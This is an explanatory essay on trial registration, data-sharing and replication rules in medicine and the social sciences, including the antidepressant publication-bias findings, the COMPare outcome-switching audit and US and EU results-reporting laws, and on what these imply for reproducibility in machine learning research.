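# Trial registration, data-sharing mandates and replication rules in other sciences, and what they imply for machine learning

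## What registration, sharing and replication rules are meant to fix

Journals, funders and governments set registration, data-sharing and replication rules so that outsiders can check published results. Since 2005, for example, leading medical journals have required investigators to enter a clinical trial's design in a public registry before the first participant enrols. Many psychologists now record their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance, some economics journals rerun a paper's code before publishing it, and molecular biologists deposit gene and protein data in public databases. Machine learning researchers have adopted some of these practices, and *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) argues that they should adopt more.

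Registration, sharing and replication rules mainly address not fraud but the ways a body of research can mislead readers even if every author is honest. Some studies are never published, some authors choose an outcome after seeing the results, and mistakes survive when nobody else can rerun the analysis.

### Chance findings and the choice of outcomes

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant, or positive, if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time when no real effect exists. Suppose a team tests a useless drug and measures a single outcome. It has a 5% chance of a false positive and a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If it measures k outcomes that vary independently of one another, the chance of finding nothing on any of them is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times, so the chance of at least one false positive is

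1 − 0.95^k

which comes to 23% for five outcomes, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. A team that measures twenty things and reports whichever one worked will, more often than not, have something to report about a drug that does nothing.

The US drug regulator's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2022) gives 22% for ten outcomes, because it counts only the false positives that favour the drug, each with a 2.5% chance. Outcomes in a real trial also tend to move together (a patient who sleeps better will often report a better mood), which lowers the chance of at least one false positive. So 40% is on the high side for ten outcomes, but choosing among doses, time points and subgroups of patients creates the same problem. The FDA advises fixing all of these, and the analyses, in advance.

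This can happen without bad faith. A researcher who sees that the sleep scores changed and the mood scores did not can sincerely come to believe that the study was always about sleep. Readers then see one test at the 5% level and have no way to learn that nine others were run.

Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), an American programme, runs survey experiments for researchers on representative samples of adults. Its questionnaires are public, which makes it possible to measure how much researchers leave out of their papers. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2015), in *Underreporting in Political Science Survey Experiments*, compared the questionnaires with the resulting papers. Roughly 60% of the papers left out outcomes, 30% left out experimental conditions, and about 80% left out at least one outcome or condition. Some of these omissions will have been innocent trimming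 for length, but readers can't tell which ones from the paper alone.

### When only the positive studies appear

Whole studies go unreported, as well as individual outcomes. In *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, Colquhoun (2014) gave an example of 1,000 tests of candidate drugs, each with one outcome, where 100 of the drugs work. The tests have 80% power, meaning they detect a real effect four times in five, so they yield 80 true positives. They also yield 45 false positives, which is 5% of the 900 drugs that don't work. Of the 125 positive results, 36% are therefore wrong.

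That 36% is the same whether or not the negative studies are published. But if all 1,000 studies are in print, a sensible reader sees 875 failures beside the 125 successes and discounts the successes accordingly. Publishing only the positives hides those failures. The figure also depends heavily on how many of the drugs work. If half of them did, Colquhoun's error rate would drop to 6%. John Ioannidis's *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* makes an argument that depends on the same proportion.

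If both faults occur together, so that every team measures ten independent outcomes and publishes if any one of them is positive, about 40% of the 900 useless drugs, or 361, produce a paper. Even if all 100 working drugs do too, 78% of the published successes concern drugs that do nothing.

*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) uses a mathematical model to find when repeated testing corrects false claims. Readers in the model update their belief in a claim with each published result, using Bayes' rule, without allowing for unpublished results. With a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, a positive result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 16 (0.80 divided by 0.05), and a negative one divides them by 4.75 (0.95 divided by 0.20). Experiments on a false claim come out negative 19 times in 20, so belief in it would collapse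 if every result were published. But by the model's formula, if negative results are published at less than about 9% of the rate for positive ones, the average published paper *raises* belief in the false claim, so more research makes the error worse. A stricter standard of proof doesn't help. Nissen and colleagues found that with weaker tests (60% power), false claims were likely to become accepted as fact unless negative results were published at least 20% as often as positive ones.

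Real literatures have come close to those thresholds. Among the 74 antidepressant studies registered with the FDA that Nissen and colleagues took as their benchmark, 37 of the 38 positive studies were published as positive. Only 3 of the 24 negative studies were published as negative, and another five were recast as positive. Negative results were therefore reported as negative at about an eighth of the rate at which positive results were reported as positive. Unlike the model's readers, real readers have heard of publication bias, but to correct for it they need to know how many studies are missing, and they usually don't.

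In the social sciences, publication bias can be measured using TESS, which keeps a record of every study it ran. *Publication bias in the social sciences* (2014) followed 221 of these studies and found that strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results. *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, a later study of newer TESS projects, found that researchers still left insignificant results unwritten, but much less often than in the previous decade. The bias persists, and *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) found that among about 100,000 political science articles from 2010 to 2024, fewer than 2% of those that used statistics reported only null findings in the abstract. This figure needs careful interpretation because most articles report several tests, and a single significant result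 keeps an article out of the count.

### Errors that nobody can see

The remaining fault is the plain mistake. In April 2024 *Nature* published a paper by Kotz, Levermann and Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). *The economic commitment of climate change* estimated that climate change would lower incomes worldwide by about 19% by mid-century. A network of central banks and financial supervisors based its updated climate scenarios on the paper, according to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken*.

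The paper had passed peer review. In August 2025 a published critique traced much of the result to the data for Uzbekistan. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the figures for 1995 to 1999 had been converted at market exchange rates instead of by purchasing power, which produced a large, spurious jump in the country's output in 2000. A second critique found that the authors had understated their uncertainty because they treated neighbouring regions as separate evidence. Fixing the data and adding controls moved the estimate from 19% to 17%. Allowing for the links between regions widened the likely range from 11–29% to 6–31%. The authors retracted the paper in December 2025, and one of the critics told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revised analysis still missed many of those links.

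Rerunning the original code on the original data would not have caught the Uzbek error, because the mistake was in the data and the result would have been the same 19%. To find it, people had to be able to open the dataset, notice that one country looked odd, and check how the result changed without it.

Critics cannot get the data behind most papers. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample of 600 papers from 62 journals and looked for the data behind each, writing to the authors where necessary. They obtained the authors' data for 24% of the papers, but could get neither data nor code for roughly 72%.

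One hidden mistake in machine learning is leakage, in which information about the test answers gets into the data a model learns from and makes its score too high. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* reports that leakage had affected hundreds of papers across dozens of fields. One cancer study in *Nature* was cited more than 600 times before anyone noticed its leakage.

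### What each remedy can and cannot catch

Registering studies before they begin creates a public list, so anyone can count the studies that were never published, and a dated record of planned outcomes to compare with the finished papers. TESS accidentally served as a registry, which is why the best counts of missing studies and missing outcomes in social science come from it. But somebody still has to compare each entry with the paper to find discrepancies, and an entry as vague as "mental health at follow-up" leaves researchers nearly as free to choose their outcomes as before. Registration also doesn't prevent calculation errors, such as using a wrong exchange rate, because a team can make them while following its plan exactly.

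Data and code sharing happens after the work is done. It exposes mistakes like the Uzbek one and lets critics try a different analysis, but it does not reveal experiments that nobody reported. Bell and Kampman describe how a machine learning team tries various ideas against a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) and writes up the most promising. The team's released code may reproduce the published score exactly, but a reader still cannot tell whether that score came from the first attempt or the fiftieth. A shared dataset sometimes reveals unreported outcomes, in columns not mentioned in the paper, but only if the researchers left them in.

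Verification means that someone else actually does the work again. Researchers have used the words for it loosely, and the definitions in the Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) separate three checks:

- Reproducibility is getting the same result from the same data with the same analysis.
- Robustness is getting a similar result from the same data with other reasonable analyses.
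- Replicability is getting a similar result when the same question is put to new data.

A reproducibility check catches transcription errors and code that does not do what the paper describes. Because it uses the original data, it cannot detect errors in those data or false positives that arose by chance. Robustness checks show whether a finding depends on one particular analytic choice. Only new data can reveal that a finding arose by chance, and large teams of psychologists have collected new data to test for this. But a failed replication does not identify the cause of the failure, and rechecking published papers does not uncover unpublished ones.

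The SCORE programme, led by the Center for Open Science, applied all three checks to the social and behavioural sciences and published its results in 2026. In its reruns, Miske and colleagues could test 143 papers, of which 53.6% reproduced exactly and 73.5% at least approximately. In the robustness study, only about a third of the re-analyses came close to the original effect size, although most reached the same broad conclusion. About half the claims replicated with new data, and the typical effect was less than half its original size. The three measures correlated only modestly with one another, so passing a rerun is only weak evidence that a paper's claims will replicate.

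True findings can fail to replicate, so a replication rate of one half does not mean that half the findings are false. Suppose every study behind Colquhoun's 125 positive results were repeated with the same 80% power. Of the 80 real effects, 64 would come out positive again, as would about one of the 45 false ones, so 52% would replicate. Of the 60 failures, 16 would be for drugs that work. The 52% is close to SCORE's figure only because of the numbers chosen. Effect sizes also normally shrink somewhat on replication, because studies that overestimate an effect by luck are the most likely to reach significance. In Colquhoun's simulation of well-powered studies, however, the overestimate was only 14%. A typical shrinkage of more than half suggests much weaker studies, heavier selection, or both.

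### What a machine learning result needs for a rerun

Rerunning a regression takes a dataset and a script. A machine learning result needs more, because training a model involves chance, specialised hardware and layers of other people's software. A checker would want:

- the code, for preparing the data and for training, tuning and testing the model, since small departures from it can change the result;
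- the data, in raw form, including the split between what the model learned from and the held-out test set used only to measure it;
- the trained weights, the numbers that the model arrived at during training, so that others can test it without training it again;
- the random seeds, which fix the starting values and the shuffling of the data;
- the versions of every software package, because an analysis that ran under one version may fail or behave differently under the next;
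- enough computing power, with a note of the processors, memory and running time that the original took.

Training with the same code, data and random seed can still produce a different model, because some operations on graphics processors give slightly different results from run to run or machine to machine. This is a strong reason to publish the weights as well.

Computational biologists have proposed a graded standard for machine learning in the life sciences, based on how much time someone else would need to reproduce an analysis. Bronze requires public data, trained models and source code, all in lasting archives; a page on a code-hosting site such as GitHub is not enough. Silver requires that a single command install all the supporting software, that researchers document the order of the steps and the machine they used, and that every random element be made deterministic. Gold requires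 that one command rerun the entire analysis, from downloading the data to drawing the figures. Where privacy rules out open data, they ask researchers to provide controlled access and release the model. Where training is too expensive to repeat, they ask for the intermediate outputs, so that others can at least check the last stages.

The evidence so far suggests that the step up to bronze matters most. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat 30 highly cited AI studies but had to drop eight because the data or hardware was practically out of reach. Among the rest, they fully or partly reproduced 86% of those that shared code and data, against 33% of those that shared only data. Failure was associated with poor documentation of the data but not of the code, which could be messy, incomplete or unversioned as long as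 it was shared. The social sciences show a similar pattern. Miske and colleagues reproduced 75% of papers exactly when they had both data and code, about 43% with data alone, and 11% when they had to rebuild the dataset from its sources.

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of empirical papers at five AI conferences with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. It then estimated how many findings would reproduce by applying the 86% and 33% from Gundersen and colleagues as fixed rates. The rise in sharing is a direct count, but the rise in reproducibility is an extrapolation from that earlier study's small sample of 22 AI papers, all of them highly cited.

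## Clinical trial registration as a condition of publication

Medical researchers called for a public list of trials long before editors required one. In 1986 R. J. Simes argued in the *Journal of Clinical Oncology* for an international registry as an answer to publication bias. If investigators register a trial before anyone knows its result, the result cannot affect whether the trial is listed.

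In 1997 the US Congress ordered a national registry for trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. The registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, was running by 1999, according to *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* (Rasmussen, Lee and Bero, 2009). It opened to the public in 2000. Few researchers used it at first. The main exception was cancer research, where listing a trial helped investigators recruit patients.

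Pressure for a stricter rule came from a dispute over antidepressants. In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that the company had concealed trials of its drug paroxetine in children. That September the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its 11 member journals, including the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), *The Lancet* and *JAMA*, would stop considering unregistered trials. *Compliance of clinical trial registries with the World Health Organization minimum data set* describes the move as a response to failures to report the harms of antidepressants.

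Investigators had to register any trial that began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005 before its first patient enrolled. They had until 13 September to register trials already under way. The editors exempted early studies of a drug's toxicity and of how the body processes it. They would accept any registry that was free, searchable, open to everyone and run by a non-profit body, but at the time they knew of only one that qualified, ClinicalTrials.gov.

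### What an entry contains, and why companies complied

*Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) lists 20 items, drawn up by advisers to the World Health Organization, that the editors adopted in May 2005. Some identify the trial by its number, registration date, funders, sponsors and contacts. Others describe the design, including the condition, the treatment, the comparison, who may take part and how many people the investigators plan to enrol. The items that guard against outcome switching are the primary outcome, which is the main result the trial is designed to test, and the key secondary outcomes. The investigators must state when they will measure each one, such as blood pressure at 12 months, so that they cannot choose among time points afterwards.

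Some companies disclosed little when they registered their trials. De Angelis and colleagues complained that some entries listed the drug's name as "investigational drug", and warned that they would treat uninformative entries as inadequate.

Registrations still rose quickly. *The ICMJE and URM* (Van der Weyden, 2007), an account by one of the committee's members, reports that ClinicalTrials.gov held 13,153 trials before the deadline and 22,714 just after it, an increase of 73%. The share of entries with a vague description of the treatment fell from 12% to 2%, although two large drug companies still used such descriptions in 11% to 22% of their entries. *Registration of clinical trials* (Bhatt, 2008) reports that by April 2007 the registry had passed 40,000 trials and was gaining more than 200 a week.

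Companies had at first resisted registration, which Bhatt attributes to fears that it would be a burden and stifle competition. The industry also planned its own database as an alternative. BioCentury's *Journals to require trial registration* (2004) reported that the industry's American trade association confirmed, on the day the editors announced their rule, that the database would open in October. According to *Journal editors issue new requirements*, it was to hold positive and negative results from controlled trials completed since October 2002, for members' drugs on sale in the United States. It would have left out drugs that never reached the market and given readers no dated record of what each trial was originally meant to measure.

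The editors prevailed mostly because they controlled access to leading journals, which both companies and academics needed. Companies wanted their trials published there so that doctors would prescribe their drugs, and investigators' careers depended on publishing there. The rule also required less than companies had feared. Early-stage trials were exempt, and a sponsor could list an unapproved drug under a company serial number. Governments were moving in the same direction, and in 2007 a US law required registration for many trials.

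### What the FDA's files showed about antidepressants

The size of the problem that prompted the rule became clear in 2008. Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must submit their trials to the FDA, so the agency's files work as a registry even for unpublished trials. For *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) obtained the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, covering 74 studies and 12,564 patients, and searched the journals for matching papers. Nissen and colleagues later used these studies as the benchmark for their model.

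The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 studies (51%) positive. Companies and investigators left 23 of the studies, with 3,449 participants, unpublished. Of the 51 published in journals, 48 (94%) appeared positive. The percentage was higher in the journals because, of the 36 studies the FDA considered negative or questionable, 22 were never published and 11 were published as positive. Only the remaining 3 were published as not positive.

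Reporting has since improved, though not completely. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis for newer antidepressants. Journal articles matched the FDA's conclusion for all 15 positive trials and for 7 of the 15 negative ones, compared with 3 of the 24 clearly negative trials of the older drugs. Registration may have contributed, but so may the 2007 law and the embarrassment caused by the 2008 findings. Fifteen negative trials are too few to separate these causes.

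### Heart trials before and after 2000

If registration stops investigators from choosing their outcomes after the fact, fewer trials should report success. The most striking evidence of such a decline comes from heart disease trials. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) between 1970 and 2012. They included only trials costing more than $500,000 a year because nearly all of those are published, so missing studies are unlikely to explain any trend. For each trial, they recalculated the effect on the primary outcome and classed it as a benefit, a harm or null (no statistically significant difference).

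Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a benefit (57%), 12 were null and one showed harm. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, two showed a benefit (8%), 22 were null and one showed harm.

Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to present that measure as the primary outcome, as many as 14 of the 25 trials (56%) could have counted as successes, which is almost exactly the rate among the earlier trials.

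This suggests how the earlier trials could have reached 57%, but it doesn't show that they did so by switching outcomes. None of them was registered before publication, so nobody can use the registry to check whether the published outcomes were the planned ones. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not specify a primary outcome.

The figures also do not prove that registration caused the fall. Investigators registered none of the earlier trials before publication and all of the later ones, so anything else that changed around 2000 would fit the data equally well. Kaplan and Irvin found evidence against some of these other explanations. The later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones, so the new treatments did not face stronger comparisons overall. Industry support was very common among the later trials and would be expected to push results the other way. But routine heart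 care had improved, which leaves a new treatment less to add, and the NHLBI had become directly involved in running nearly 80% of the later trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot call the link causal.

The paper's list of trials shows that the primary outcomes also changed, which probably explains some of the fall in successes. About half of the earlier trials had a primary outcome such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, and these supplied 10 of the 17 successes. Only four of the later trials had such an outcome. The rest counted deaths, heart attacks and other illness, which are generally harder to change than a measurement. The change in outcomes can't explain the whole fall, because roughly half of the earlier trials that counted illness or death also found a benefit, compared with one of the 21 later ones.

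The other problem is that many of the later trials must have been enrolling patients before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, since 18 of the 25 first received funding before 2000. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry came before publication, whereas the ICMJE requires an entry before the first patient enrolls. So in many of these trials, the registry can't have fixed the primary outcome at the start. If anything did, it was more likely the trial's own protocol and the NHLBI's supervision.

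### Registered and unregistered trials compared

A fairer test would compare registered and unregistered trials from the same period. Rasmussen and colleagues did this for 25 drugs that the FDA approved for cancer between 2000 and 2005. They found 137 reports of randomised trials, 54 of them from trials registered before the year of first publication. They expected the registered trials to report fewer successes, but the odds that a report favoured the new drug were 1.29 times as high for registered trials, after adjustment for sample size, sponsorship and other features. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.54 to 3.08, so the data are compatible with registration nearly halving the odds or tripling them.

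Even here the publication dates differed, with about half of the reports from registered trials appearing in 2007 or 2008, against 8% of the others. All 25 drugs had also been approved, so their main trials had presumably gone well and investigators would have had less reason to look for a better outcome.

Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, compared trials within the same meta-analysis, which pools trials on a single question, so that the treatment and condition were the same. In the 32 meta-analyses that allowed this comparison, trials registered late or not at all had odds ratios 0.81 times those of trials registered on time. If a treatment cut the odds of death by 20% in the trials registered on time, the other trials would, by this estimate, show a cut of about 35%.

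That would be a serious exaggeration if it were real, but the confidence interval (0.65 to 1.02) just includes no difference. Small or badly run trials may also be more likely to register late and to overstate their effects, and the sample was too small to separate the effects of trial size and quality from that of registration. The two studies are consistent with a moderate effect of registration on reported results, but neither supports one as large as the fall in the NHLBI trials.

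### Late registration

The effect is hard to find partly because many investigators did not follow the rule. *Registration of published randomized trials* (Trinquart, Dunn and Bourgeois, 2018) pooled 40 studies that had checked the registries for a total of 8,773 published trials. Investigators had registered 53% of the trials, and in the studies that recorded the timing, they had registered only 20% before enrolment began. Some of these trials started before the rule existed, but even among those that began after 2005, only about 65% were registered. The proportion registered on time rose from 3% of trials published in 2009 to 21% of those published in 2013.

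Late registration still reveals that a trial exists, but the entry is a much less useful record of the plan because the investigators may already have seen some of the data when they wrote it.

Leading journals did better than average but did not fully enforce their own policy. *Registration of randomized controlled trials in nursing journals* cites a study of 698 trials in five of the ICMJE's founding journals, 96% of which gave a registration number. Investigators had registered only 60% of them in advance. The number alone does not show when a trial was registered, so a reader has to check the registry and compare the registration date with the trial's start date.

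Scott, Rucklidge and Mulder (2015), in *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials*, examined trials in five psychiatry journals that required registration in advance. Of 181 trials subject to the requirement, investigators had registered 60 on time and with a clearly defined primary outcome. In 17 of those 60, the primary outcome in the paper differed from the one in the registry. In another 17, the two matched only because someone had edited the registry entry after the trial began, in one case after submitting the paper. The remaining 26 trials, or 14% of the 181, did what the rule intends. The drug industry, which had resisted registration, had the best record, with 37% of company-funded trials doing so, compared with 6% of those with private non-industry funding.

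Enforcement is still weak. Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, traced 176 trials that were submitted to the journal between 2019 and 2021 and had not been properly registered in advance. Most had been registered, but typically about six months after the first patient enrolled. *The BMJ* accepted one of them, whose authors had tried to register in time but had given a wrong email address. Of the 176 trials, 155 (88%) were published somewhere, 96 of them in journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE's recommendations. Only 24 of the published papers disclosed the problem. When *The BMJ* began asking authors directly whether they had registered in advance, 72 late registrants answered, and 60 of them incorrectly said yes. Some may have misunderstood the question or confused ethical approval with registration.

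The ICMJE does not check whether journals that claim to follow its recommendations do so. In April 2025 it stopped publishing its list of such journals because of doubts about the list's accuracy.

One respectable argument for leniency comes from Habibzadeh (2011), who pointed out in *Clinical trial registration* that the rule is meant to get every trial reported, and that an editor who rejects an unregistered trial may help to bury it. Blanco and colleagues' figures suggest this seldom happens, since nearly nine in ten of the trials were published, usually within about a year and a half. The same figures show that researchers now lose little by being rejected. A journal could meet Habibzadeh's concern by publishing such trials with a clear statement that registration was late, but 121 of the 155 papers neither admitted this nor gave the two dates that would have revealed it.

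### Checking papers against their entries

Even a timely and precise registry entry has no effect on a paper unless somebody compares the two. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) describes an audit in late 2015 in which a team at Oxford did this for every trial in five leading medical journals over six weeks, and wrote to the journals about each discrepancy. The team judged the papers against CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting randomised trials that all five journals were listed as endorsing. CONSORT allows authors to change their outcomes after a trial has started, but they must say so in the paper and explain why.

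For each trial, a researcher first looked for a protocol dated before the trial began. If there was none, the researcher used the last archived version of the registry entry from before the start date. The researcher then listed every planned outcome, checked which ones appeared in the paper and its appendices, and noted any new outcomes that the authors had not declared as new. A second researcher checked the work, and a senior colleague then repeated it. The team counted openly declared changes as correct reporting. Assessing each trial took between one and seven hours.

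Of the 67 trials, 58 had undeclared discrepancies. Authors correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per trial. The team sent 58 letters, and the journals published 23 of them.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
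| *The BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| NEJM | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |

The two journals that refused every letter had the best record on primary outcomes. NEJM reported 27 of 28 correctly, and nearly all its discrepancies concerned secondary or added outcomes. So the figure of 58 trials out of 67 does not mean that 58 trials had swapped their primary outcome. Thirteen left out at least one planned primary outcome.

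The editors gave several defences. *NEJM* wrote that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT and lacked the space to print every secondary outcome. *JAMA* objected that the letters were vague and repetitive, and regarded inaccurate registry entries as the responsibility of the people who run the registries. *Annals* published a long critique arguing that registry entries are often vague or out of date, that protocols are a better guide, and that prespecification is "not an altar at which to worship". It had reviewed the trials in question and found nothing that would change their interpretation.

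Some of this criticism is fair, since a count of discrepancies does not measure bias and the audit did not try to establish whether the changes had made the treatments look better. Other research suggests that such changes often do. A 2015 review, which Goldacre and colleagues summarise, found eight studies of this question, in which switching outcomes favoured significant results in about half of the trials. Editors are also right that investigators sometimes have good reasons to change an outcome.

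The other defences are weaker. Lack of space is a poor reason for omitting planned outcomes from papers that add five unplanned ones. *Annals* preferred protocols to registries, but none of its five trials had a public protocol dating from before the trial began. One paper had promised its protocol on request, but when the team asked for it, the company said it was confidential. *Annals* later corrected the statement, and in April 2016 it changed its instructions to require authors to supply protocols for publication, which it said it had already planned to do. NEJM gave journalists a list of six supposed errors in the team's assessment of one trial. Goldacre and colleagues rejected all six. In one of them, NEJM had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended. The team acknowledges two mistakes of its own among 756 discrepancies.

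Twenty of the teams that had run the trials also replied. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed their letters in a companion paper and found errors in nearly all of them, but two of the objections deserve more weight than the paper gave them. One came from a team that had measured depression and anxiety at several points over two years, and complained that the audit counted each time point as a separate outcome. CONSORT rightly treats them as separate, because a team could otherwise pick the best one. But this team had reported them all, so the audit's count of 21 undeclared outcomes overstates the problems with its paper.

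The other objection came from investigators in a trial of blood-pressure drugs, who said they had fixed their outcomes before unblinding, when researchers learn which patients received which drug. This is a real protection, because researchers who don't know who took what can't easily choose the outcome that favours the drug. But readers could not confirm the timing from the records. The trial had several conflicting sets of outcomes in different places, including two versions on ClinicalTrials.gov from the same year, and the paper did not explain the changes, although CONSORT requires it to.

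NEJM also argued that checking was unnecessary because "any interested reader" could compare the paper with the protocol and the registry. Registration's main achievement is that readers can now do this. Before registries, no reader outside the FDA could have done it for most trials. But the comparison took a trained team up to seven hours per trial, and journals did not publish most of the letters reporting its findings. Only one of the 58 trials received a formal correction to its outcomes, from *The BMJ*. The team had hoped to continue the audit but gave up because of the workload and the rejections.

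Journals could do the same work with less effort, since an editor who notices a mismatch before publication can ask the authors to explain it. The latest version of the guidelines makes the task a little easier. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, ask authors to give the date of registration, say where readers can find the protocol, and report any outcome that was not planned in advance, with the reason. Blanco and colleagues would add the date the first patient enrolled, in both the abstract and the text. Readers could then spot a late registration by comparing the two dates, but finding a switched outcome would still mean checking the registry entry against the paper.

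## Laws that require trial results to be published

The journal editors' rule affects only trials that somebody wants to publish. If a drug fails and the investigators never write a paper, the registry shows that the trial took place but not how it turned out. Legislators in the United States and Europe have tried to close this gap by requiring the sponsor (the company, university or hospital responsible for a trial) to post a summary of the results in a registry by a deadline, whether or not a paper appears.

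### Who must report in the United States, and by when

Congress passed the FDA Amendments Act in 2007, and the health department issued the detailed rule implementing it in 2016. *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, a briefing by the law firm McDermott, sets out which trials the law covers. They must test an FDA-regulated drug, biological product or medical device by giving it to participants. They must also have a site in the United States, have the FDA's permission to test an experimental product, or use a product made in the United States and exported for research. Phase 1 trials, which are small early studies mainly of safety, are exempt, and so are feasibility studies of devices.

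Results are normally due within a year of the primary completion date, when investigators collect the last data on the primary outcome. Sponsors must post the primary and secondary outcomes and any adverse events, but they can request an extension or a waiver. The 2016 rule extended this requirement to products the FDA had never approved. This matters because companies often abandon drugs that fail, and the results of those trials are the most likely to go unpublished.

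*Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a public tracker run by the Bennett Institute in Oxford, treats the law as effectively in force for all covered trials only from January 2018, more than ten years after Congress passed it.

When results are missing, the FDA first sends the sponsor a pre-notice, a letter asking it to check its records and submit any results that are due. The agency then reviews the reply and the registry. If it finds a violation, it issues and publishes a formal notice of noncompliance, and the sponsor has 30 days to comply, according to a news report from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs staff. If the sponsor still does nothing, the FDA "generally intends to seek civil money penalties", according to its guidance.

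The law allows a total fine of up to $10,000 for all the violations dealt with in a single proceeding. If the sponsor doesn't correct a violation within 30 days of the notice, the government can add up to $10,000 for each further day until it does. CenterWatch's *FDA Finalizes Enforcement Procedure for ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* incorrectly gives the initial fine as $10,000 per violation. In a single case over 20 missing trials, that would allow an initial fine of $200,000, when the actual maximum is $10,000. The daily fine is the more serious threat, because a sponsor that ignored a notice for a year could owe about $3.4 million. These amounts come from the 2007 law, and the current maximums are somewhat higher because the government adjusts them for inflation. The government can also withhold federal grants, seek an injunction or prosecute.

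### Eight notices and no fines

The FDA has hardly used these powers. As of late April 2026, it had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to two lawyers, Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. It had imposed no fines. The table of notices on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page names five companies, one foundation and two doctors. Six of the eight cases have a response letter, dated three and a half to ten months after the notice, and the table lists no fines.

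TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting, wrote in *French health groups challenge public funders INSERM and CNRS* (2018) that the FDA was preparing to "(finally)" impose fines. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM) later petitioned the agency to start fining sponsors and to publish its pre-notices. In its February reply, the FDA (2024) agreed to publish the pre-notices but, citing its discretion, would not commit to fines, as Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* describes.

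On 30 March 2026, the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack required results or had not passed the registry's quality check. It called the messages an extra step before any further action. The FDA had found that 29.6% of studies that were past their deadline and highly likely to fall under the law had no results at all. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results* points out that the agency did not disclose which years this figure covered or how many of the studies tested drugs and how many tested devices, which makes it hard to interpret closely.

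Enforcement has continued at about the same pace as before. In October 2026 the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold accept that this happens in a few cases, but in their experience results usually go unreported because of missed deadlines, staff departures, confusion over whose job it is to report, or sponsors that no longer exist. They work for the industry, which may bias their account, but the European record gives it some support.

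### Europe's older guideline

In 2012 the European Commission issued a guideline telling sponsors to post results on the EU Clinical Trials Register within 12 months of a trial's end. The guideline had no formal means of enforcement. In 2018 a team at Oxford checked the 7,274 trials whose results were due and found results for 49.5%, according to Endpoints News' *Pharma companies outperform institutions in European clinical trial reporting*. Ben Goldacre, who had also run the COMPare audit of switched outcomes, co-led the team.

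Drug companies had failed to post results for about 32% of their due trials, compared with about 90% for sponsors outside industry, according to Kelland's *Half of Europe's clinical trials fail to report results despite EU rule*. Among sponsors with at least 50 trials on the register, the 11 that had reported every due trial were all companies, and the 32 that had reported none were all hospitals, universities or research institutes. The University of Nottingham had posted results for one of its 17 overdue trials.

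Companies had a better record than universities, which fits neglect better than a wish to protect products, since a university seldom has a drug to sell. Companies that develop drugs deal with regulators regularly and employ people to file the documents. In a university, the duty to report often fell to an investigator who had moved on to the next grant and might never have heard of the requirement. Neglect can still bias the evidence, because researchers have less reason to write up disappointing results. Companies were not blameless either, since they left almost a third of their trials unreported.

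The Oxford team also found so many errors and contradictions in the register that for some trials nobody could tell whether the sponsor had complied. Their paper, *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, warns that these inconsistencies might stop even regulators from assessing compliance.

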